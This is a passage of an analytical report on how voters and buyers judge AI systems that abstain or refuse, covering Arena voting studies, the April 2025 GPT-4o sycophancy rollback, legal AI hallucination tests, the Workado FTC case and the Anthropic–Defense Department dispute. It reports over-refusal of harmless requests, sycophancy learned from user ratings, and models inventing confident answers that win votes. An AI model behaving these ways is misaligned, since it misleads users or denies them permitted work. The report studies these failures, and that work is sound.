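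Many questions have no factual answer to check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found only 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Two users picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the system until it made something up. A buyer with that kind of knowledge could learn much more from a demo than most voters do.

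Even an accurate ranking of models would help little in judging how accurate a particular answer is. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that more capable models are more accurate on average, but that most of the variation in accuracy is between answers from the same model.

Votes are good evidence of what people prefer on first reading, on a scale no laboratory could match. They can't show how much harm a system prevents by withholding a wrong answer, because they record nothing that happens later. Someone who copies a false notice period into a letter may discover the error weeks after voting for the system that supplied it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, describes its own ranking as a measure of preference.

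### How refusals fare

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how often refusals win on Arena, using 49,938 pairs of replies from single-question conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted all the replies into five kinds. The classifier was correct on 88% of the labelled replies not used in training.

In an "ethical" refusal, the model cites safety, law or morality, so it is following a rule. In a "technical" refusal, it cites its own limits, such as missing information or no access to live data. Technical refusals include what this report calls abstention, but the classifier could not detect whether the model was withholding a good answer. Pasch also separated refusals from disclaimers, in which the model mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts the task.

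In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to judge the same pairs. The models' judgments included far fewer ties than people's did, so the last three columns of the table compare only wins and losses.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Win rate among people | Wins per 100 losses: people | Wins per 100 losses: GPT-4o | Wins per 100 losses: Llama 3 |
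|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87% | 36% | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1% | 38% | 112 | 101 | 100 |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 6% | 30% | 77 | 91 | 83 |
| Technical refusal | 3% | 16% | 35 | 45 | 37 |
| Ethical refusal | 3% | 8% | 16 | 62 | 46 |

People disliked both kinds of refusal, but they disliked ethical ones more. Technical refusals beat ordinary answers 13% of the time, and ethical refusals did so 4% of the time. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and other factors, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

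Many of the ethical refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful content, found nothing to flag in 70% of the refused requests, including light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged requests and 11% on flagged ones, so voters gave only a little more credit when there was a clear reason to refuse. Longer ethical refusals did better, but length made no significant difference for technical refusals.

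Low win rates for technical refusals don't prove that voters prefer false answers, because the other model often had a good answer. But one of Pasch's examples shows how voters could reward a made-up answer. If a user asks two models without live data for the current gold price, one might say it lacks the data while the other states a price anyway. The second reply looks more useful, and Pasch's data record which reply won but not whether it was true.

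By a rough calculation, a model that doesn't know the answer would gain votes by inventing one unless voters noticed more than about 31% of such inventions. If a tie counts as half a win, technical refusals scored 0.355 on average and ordinary answers 0.515. The calculation assumes that an invented answer scores as well as an ordinary one when voters miss the invention, and always loses when they notice it. The true threshold is probably higher, because some of the ties must have come from pairs in which both models declined.

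The AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than people did, but did not rate technical refusals more favourably. In a similar adjusted comparison, a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 20 points with both people and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Pasch suggests that AI judges favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to prioritise safety. Developers who use such judges in training could therefore produce a system that often cites rules but rarely says when it doesn't know something.

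These votes date from before 2025, and fewer models could search the web then. Pasch also warns that Arena's visitors choose to take part and may differ from other users. Chiang and colleagues expected these visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and a hobbyist who wants to see what a model can do has little reason to reward it for stopping.

Refusals may also affect which vendors gain customers. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model competition between proprietary and open-source models. The proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete on risky requests. The market shares are estimated from votes rather than sales, and the models refused because of rules, not because they were unsure of the answer.

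### Testing many versions in private

A vendor can test several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and that Google tested ten between January and March.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

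LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the identical entries overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also rejects a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions varied. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point lead wins less than 52% of the time. LMArena says that any developer could test privately under a policy published in March 2024. It also planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

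Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena was defending its own ranking. But their main claims are compatible. A lucky score fades as votes accumulate, which supports LMArena. But if the chosen version really is better at winning votes than the others, it keeps its advantage.

LMArena sees this private testing as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best models. That is true if voters reward what matters to the buyer. But Pasch's results suggest that a version that guesses plausibly when unsure will often beat one that says "I don't know". More private tests would then make the developer more likely to release a version that guesses. Neither side measured whether the winning versions abstained less.

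Developers can also train on Arena data. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9% by making Arena data 70% of the training mix. Gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena points out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would react the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company published two accounts of what went wrong.

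The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company believes the thumbs data probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the size of the contribution.

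Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including most of those that examined behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

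The user trial was also a weak check on the training. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had made the model more pleasing to users but less candid, a trial that counted the same feedback was likely to give it a good result.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of full use, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers.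 It also said it would block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the user trials looked good.

Buyers can make the same mistake after a demo. OpenAI could count the quick approvals from people who tried the update, but the experts could not put their vague unease into numbers. A specialist on a buying committee who feels that a product agrees too readily may likewise be overruled because the product has good ratings. OpenAI could restore the old version in a day, but a buyer who has signed a contract usually can't reverse the decision that quickly.

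The episode is weaker evidence that users come to dislike flattery. OpenAI did not publish ratings from before and after the release, or say how many people complained or stopped using ChatGPT. The episode also did not directly concern abstention, although a user might also press thumbs-down after a sensible "I don't know".

### When voters gain experience

Quick approval would matter less if people's preferences changed as they gained experience. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested part of this idea in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only models that did not change during that period, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their questions or the site.

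Voters became harsher over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for differences in the questions and changes to the site. Repeat voters, whom they identified by IP address, also became harsher, and new voters in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than new voters in 2023.

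Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, so voters had not changed their minds about which model was better. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI improved, and that newer models only kept pace. The average model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten the average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time, but the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%.

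This gives no sign that experience alone leads people to value caution, though the study compared stronger and weaker models rather than cautious and reckless ones. Arena's voters saw better and better answers from other models, but they never found out from the site which of their earlier choices had been wrong. A company's staff, however, may have to correct the errors of a system they use every day, and could come to prefer one that makes fewer.

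Rising standards can also distort a pilot. If a company tries one system in spring and a rival in autumn, its staff may judge the second more harshly even if the two are equally good. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift for a given model by using votes from the same month on other unchanged models. A buyer could do something similar by testing both systems at the same time, or by including the same reference system in each pilot.

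## Surveys, interviews and cases from real purchases

Arena's visitors risk nothing when they vote. Buyers have more reason to look closely, because they commit money and may have to use the product for years. But no study has directly measured whether buyers can tell a cautious AI system from an incapable one. Researchers could test this by giving buyers two systems like A and B in the earlier example and asking which was withholding good answers. Existing surveys cover obstacles, budgets and trust, and interviews have mostly covered how a purchase came about. The results can at least show whether buyers look for restraint.

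### Surveys of buyers

The Fortune article *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (Yen, 2026) described a survey of 123 senior managers with a median of 22 years' experience. A third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. About 70% did not measure the effect of the AI they already had, and a company that doesn't count errors can't tell when a system avoids them.

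The survey has some limitations. Yen founded Operator Collective, the venture capital firm that ran it, and wrote the article as advice to founders who sell AI to large companies. Axios' *Companies struggle to scale AI tools* (2026) reports that the respondents came from the firm's own network. Snyder writes in *Same scoreboard, new robots* that they included people at Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of them work for companies that sell AI. Small hospitals and school districts probably find testing harder than these respondents do. Yen's article also doesn't give the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether respondents picked "lack of capacity" from a list or the firm applied that label to answers in their own words.

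The respondents wanted AI that completes whole workflows without waiting for a person, and complained of tools that "required too much pull". But they also had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, law and compliance. These demands conflict over restraint. An agent that stops to ask about a doubtful invoice is less likely to make an error, but the workflow has to wait for a person. Yen's list of what buyers want includes initiative, connections to existing software and specialist knowledge, but it does not include knowing when to stop.

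Fortune (2025) reported on a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 43% trusted AI agents only with limited or routine tasks. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services paid for the research. Distrust of agents is an awkward result for companies that sell them, though it could help sell tools for supervising them.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked whether organisations let AI agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the answers from July and August 2026.

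| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some changes without human review, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people with the final say on AI purchases | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |
| Expect safety and policy testing to be the reliability spending that grows most | 16% | 11% |

The first three rows cover only organisations that use autonomous agents. The 56% for August combines the 32% that already allowed such changes with the 24% that were working towards allowing them, so most of these organisations still had a person approving every change.

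The fall from July to August may reflect who answered as much as what companies do. Each wave surveyed a separate group of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. About 118 of August's 140 respondents worked where agents were in use, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of nine points either way. Large companies also seldom reverse a policy in a month. August's respondents included a larger share of purchasing decision-makers, but that does not explain the fall, because it appeared among decision-makers too.

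When a buyer requires human review, the agent has to defer to a person whether or not it would have done so by itself. This makes the agent's own restraint less urgent, because the reviewer should catch bad changes. Reviewers who record which changes they reject could also learn whether the agent tends to flag the doubtful ones.

Many of these organisations have reason to doubt their own tests. Among August respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail a customer within the past year. In an earlier report in the series, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), only one in twenty of the 157 organisations covered fully trusted automated testing. The weakness the organisations named most often was that test results don't match real use.

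The last row of the table, safety and policy testing, is the most relevant to restraint because, as Plumb explains, it covers whether an agent refuses when it should. Only 11% of respondents expected spending on it to grow more than other reliability spending, compared with 30% for human review. But respondents could choose only one category, and the question was about growth, so a company that already tested refusals thoroughly might have picked something else. The question also didn't address over-refusal.

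### How staff describe their choices

Interviews give a better idea of what happens between the first demo and the contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* is based on interviews with 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. Sales representatives had considerable influence over what staff believed AI could do, largely through demos. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might hallucinate, and said that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. The team didn't mistake caution for incapability, because it hadn't thought about false answers and so had no reason to want a system that withheld them.

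Asking the vendor did not always help. A privacy specialist said her department requested performance figures but did not know which figures would be good enough. Vendors also measured performance on their own data, which made comparison harder. One vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She turned the product down because city policy required an AI review, and that answer was unacceptable under the policy. In other cities, AI reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

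In a more encouraging case, a vendor of autonomous drones openly described where its technology was unreliable, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of those places. But the vendor had stated these limits, so the city didn't have to infer them from a drone that would not fly.

Buyers short of time often rely on a vendor's reputation. Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"*, studied two purchases at a US academic medical center with about 1,200 beds. The first was an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Someone involved in the choice took the vendor's market-leading position as a sign that the product would work. The second was a system for messages and referrals between clinicians, whose vendor had also been "a leader in the space". The scribe succeeded, but the messaging vendor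 could not deliver functions it had promised, and the hospital gave up after two years.

Reputation had favored the same decision both times. A leading position may show that a vendor sells well, but it is little evidence of when the product will hold back. The hospital's standard criteria for new technology covered risks, cost, strategy and compatibility with its patient records, but none specifically addressed when a product should hold back. This matters for a scribe, which can leave a gap where it misheard a dose or insert a plausible number. Glover and colleagues counted a purchase as successful if the technology arrived as intended, on time and within budget, so their study does not show which the scribe did. The study covers a single hospital, and two of its five authors were leaders there.

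Hospitals have more demanding methods to choose from than the usual vendor demonstration. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists such demonstrations alongside usability tests, on-site trial deployments and clinical scenarios that the hospital writes itself.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the US who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but those in product and policy wanted more evidence before making a serious decision. A software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. Another interviewee got nervous when colleagues said a product could be launched on the basis of a benchmark.

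This should limit the damage from benchmarks that reward guessing, since a high score alone doesn't settle the decision. However, a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to rule one in, which works against cautious systems. If a buyer shortlists only systems with a plain accuracy of at least 70%, they will keep the reckless system C, at 75%, and drop system A, at 58%, before running the closer tests that could have revealed the 22 right answers A was withholding. Hardy and colleagues did not study this effect, and many of their interviewees built models rather than bought them. The interviews also took place in September 2024, before AA-Omniscience offered a prominent score that penalizes errors.

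Buyers could also follow published advice without asking what a system does when it doesn't know the answer. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, an opinion article published in Newsweek on 2 December, tells buyers to do five things before they sign: check the supplier's continuity plans, secure a way to move their data, cap the price at renewal, keep control of permissions and audit trails, and agree on written measures of success.

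### Legal research tools: care or a small library?

Lawyers have unusually good reasons to ask whether an AI system's answers are right. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, and an expert can usually look up whether a legal answer is correct. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the leading legal AI products in *Hallucination-Free?* (preprint 2024, journal version 2025). The title alludes to vendors' advertising, such as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked legal citations.

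The researchers put 202 questions to three legal research tools and to GPT-4, then a leading general model. The questions ranged from general points of law to questions with a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited a source that supported it, and as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or if it was correct but lacked a proper source. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

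| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Accurate, as a share of accurate and hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 79% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 56% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | 17% | about half |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 53% |

Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI gave about three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI left most of the questions without a complete answer. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would think the two products equally reliable.

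Ask Practical Law AI probably left many questions unanswered because it searched only Practical Law, a collection of guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, and not the full body of cases and statutes. Many of the questions concerned material that the guides would not cover. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the same questions accurately, so most of them were answerable. By Backus and Little's difficulty check, many of the missing answers therefore suggest incapability rather than caution.

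The tool could still have been cautious despite its small library, because a system that finds nothing relevant should say so. But if it had been good at judging when to answer, most of the answers it did give should have been right. Only about half were, roughly the same share as for GPT-4, which answered nearly everything. The tool therefore held back often but was not good at judging when to do so. The comparison is rough because some answers classed as incomplete were correct but poorly sourced, and counting them as correct would raise the tool's share.

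Thomson Reuters also makes Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which draws on a far larger library of primary law than Ask Practical Law AI. It gave about twice as many accurate answers but also hallucinated about twice as often. The larger library seems to have led to more accurate answers and more hallucinated ones. The two products differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the library's effect. Thomson Reuters could measure that effect by testing one product with both libraries, but an outside buyer couldn't run that test.

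Even specialists had difficulty examining the right product. Thomson Reuters did not at first give the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI. The company objected that lawyers don't use that product for this kind of research, and then gave them access to the Westlaw tool. It also said its own tests of the tool, based on how customers use it, had found about 90% accuracy. Part of the gap between that figure and the study's 42% must come from the choice of questions, since the researchers deliberately included hard ones. A law firm would need to know which set of questions was closer to its own work.

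Later tests suggest that legal AI has improved, but they provide little evidence about restraint. In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of about 200 legal research questions. ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Vals AI combined accuracy, the quality of the sources and how suitable the answer was to pass on, and did not separately score abstaining when appropriate. The Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis tools from the Stanford study were not included, so the results did not help firms choose between them.

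In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no such search in this trial, produced more. Searching a well-built library can reduce false answers, whether or not the system is better at recognising what it doesn't know. All these products have since changed, so the percentages are a poor guide to the versions a firm would buy today.

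### Workado: an accuracy claim outside its range

Buyers of the legal tools could at least see when a question went unanswered. Failures were much harder to see in Workado's AI Content Detector, which classified text as written by a person or by a generative AI program. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed "over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text" from such programs.

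The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the real figure was much lower. In its complaint, it cited independent testing that found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, which is close to chance for a question with two possible answers. As an explanation, the FTC alleged that the underlying model had only been trained to classify academic text, although Workado said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

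The FTC proposed an order in April 2025, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates its final approval to 28 August. The order bars Workado from making claims about the detector's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. It settled the allegations, so no court ruled on whether they were true.

If they were, a more cautious product could have been built from the same model, one that classified academic essays and returned "I can't tell" for blog posts. It would have represented the model's limits more accurately but been less impressive in a demo. A website owner who pasted ten blog posts into each product would have received ten abstentions from the cautious one and ten confident verdicts from Workado's detector. A university that tried both on student essays would have seen no difference between them.

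Buyers could have caught this error with a small test. As calculated earlier, a ten-question demo will often miss a 5% error rate, but it can usually distinguish 98% accuracy from 53%. Suppose a buyer collects ten general texts of known origin, some written by colleagues and some by a chatbot, and accepts the detector only if it gets at least nine right. A detector with 98% accuracy passes about 98% of the time, and one with 53% accuracy passes less than 2% of the time. Customers buy a detector precisely because they don't know who wrote a text, so unless they set up such a test, they can't tell from everyday use that a verdict was wrong.

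False claims also hurt vendors who are candid about their limits. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* quotes Chris Mufarrige, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, making a similar point, that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. This is a milder form of Akerlof's problem. A rival that truthfully claimed 98% accuracy on essays and made no claim about blog posts would have lost sales to a company that claimed 98% on both. The case doesn't show how many customers believed the claim or how many would have preferred the narrower product.

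### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, rejected Anthropic's limits on the use of its Claude models after months of discussion. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of the models.

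Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were contract terms and did not make the model abstain or refuse. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used its models.

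One of Anthropic's reasons was caution in this report's sense. The company argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Because the department heard both the technical warning and the ethical position from Anthropic, an official who rejected the ethical position had a reason to discount the warning.

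The department could distinguish the limits from a lack of ability. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". An Anthropic executive gave this account, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth added that the department could choose from many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

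Anthropic declined. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. But the department evidently still wanted the product. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

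The department's main argument was about control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations, and many buyers would object to a supplier deciding which lawful uses they may make of a product. Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception, which could be unworkable in combat. He also warned in a memo that the company might disable or alter the model during an operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could do so, since it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it.

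Refusals by the model itself are a small part of the record. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's work. The court saw no sign that the agency was dissatisfied or suspected bad intent. The government's lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly, so over-refusal can count against a vendor even after the vendor has fixed it.

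Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the government's response. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the ban and the designation were unlawful. The court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor, so the case concerned the penalties, not the lost sale.

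The government won the second case, which concerned a designation under a different law. In an April order, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court upheld the designation on 25 September, finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One of the three judges dissented (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

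Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, so the legal outcome remains open. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Clearer information would not have prevented this sale from failing, whichever court is right about the law. The department knew the limits, had heard the reasons and already ran its own evaluations of each model before use. A certificate proving that Claude was unreliable in autonomous warfare might have strengthened Anthropic's technical argument, but it would not have addressed the objection that a supplier should not set the terms. By contrast, a single question to the vendor might have changed the decision of the city that bought a chatbot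 without thinking about hallucination.

The dispute could also affect what other vendors are willing to tell buyers. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, and few buyers can ban a supplier from dealing with anyone else. But a vendor that fears losing a large contract already has a reason to keep quiet about what its product can't safely do, and the city with the drones could write sensible rules only because its vendor had disclosed such limits.

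## Tests that separate caution from incapability

Few buyers can evaluate a model as thoroughly as the Defense Department, but the basic test is simple enough: tell the system to guess instead of declining to answer. It will get more questions right if it has been withholding good answers, and otherwise will mostly get more wrong.

### Inviting a model to guess

The clearest example is Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric experiment. In February 2026 they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models answered once with no scoring rule and again under rules equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the researchers told the models to always make their best guess.

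With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. Stating a penalty of 1 also improved every model's net score. Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 43 to 46. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below a system that never answers. At a penalty of 3, that means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, so they remained overconfident even when told the penalty.

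The no-penalty condition shows which models had been withholding answers. The table also includes GPT-5-mini, which overtook o4-mini when told to guess. For the other four models, the share of questions declined is calculated from the published scores and could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Declined, no rule stated | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 1% | 71% |
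| GPT-5 | 49% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini both declined often and became more accurate when told to guess, which is a sign of caution. Claude gained about 9 right answers from 33 declined questions (27%), while GPT-5-mini gained about 6 from 62 (9%). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, both models were right to decline, because most of their guesses on those questions were wrong.

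Other models respond less sensibly to stated stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered almost every question even when told that each error would lose them up to 100 points. Their confidence ratings were still useful, since all ten models lost fewer points on Humanity's Last Exam when the researchers withheld every answer whose stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty.

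A model may also abstain more because of how the rule is worded. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. A line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. A buyer can check for this by stating two different penalties in otherwise identical instructions.

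### A test for buyers

A buyer can adapt the experiment to its own work in four steps:

1. Collect about 100 questions from past work that have known answers and that the vendor has never seen. Add about 50 that nobody could answer from the material the system will have.
2. Put all of them to the system, with instructions that state the real cost of an error. Count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.
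3. Go back to the answerable questions that the system declined, and require an answer to each in a new conversation.
4. Ask a specialist to grade the answers without knowing which system or which round they came from.

The third step, requiring an answer, shows whether this system could have answered, while Backus and Little's difficulty check tests whether a competent expert could have. If a vendor's filter withholds answers after the model has written them, new instructions to the model won't release them, so the buyer needs the vendor to switch off the filter or hand over the withheld drafts.

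*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two rounds to calculate a "Refusal Index". The index estimates how closely a model's tendency to decline a question matches its tendency to get that question wrong, and a perfect match scores 1. The researchers gave five models four sets of instructions that made them more or less willing to answer. The index varied by 9% on average, compared with 39% for the share of questions declined. A vendor would therefore find it harder to change the index than the share declined just by making the system more or less cautious.

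The index measures judgement rather than knowledge. By its formula, system A in the earlier example would score about 0.8 and the weaker system B about 0.99, because nearly all the answers B withheld were wrong. A buyer who wants a capable system also needs to see how many questions it gets right when it has to answer.

The unanswerable questions need to be written carefully, because a system could learn to spot crude ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) altered answerable questions about images and documents, for example by hiding the relevant page or asking about a year the document didn't cover. Two AI models and human reviewers then checked that the altered questions were unanswerable. A law firm could similarly remove the notice clause from an old contract and ask for the notice period. It should also include contracts with conflicting clauses, since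 the models in this study abstained when evidence was missing but often tried to reconcile contradictory evidence.

Buyers should score answerable and unanswerable questions separately. On one part of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 61% of the answerable questions correctly but declined only 1% of the unanswerable ones. With a second AI agent checking its answers, the model declined 83% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 38%. An average of the two scores would show an improvement and hide the drop in accuracy.

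Before grading, the buyer should also decide what counts as an abstention. A reply might discuss a question at length without either answering it or declining to answer. For one model in Moon's study, an AI grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked only the first sentence counted 1%.

### What forty withheld answers can show

Suppose a buyer asks systems A and B the same 100 answerable questions, and each declines 40. When the buyer requires each system to answer the questions it declined, A gets 22 right and B gets 2.

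This difference is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of withheld answers that are right is 40% to 69% for A and 1% to 17% for B. The buyer can conclude that A was withholding useful answers and that B had few to withhold.

It is harder to tell whether A was too cautious. As calculated earlier, A would have gained by answering these questions if the penalty for an error was below about 1.2 times the gain from a right answer, but the confidence interval for that limit runs from 0.7 to 2.3. The test therefore supports A's decision to hold back if the penalty is three times the gain, but if the two are equal, the buyer would need more test questions to judge.

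### Accuracy at different levels of coverage

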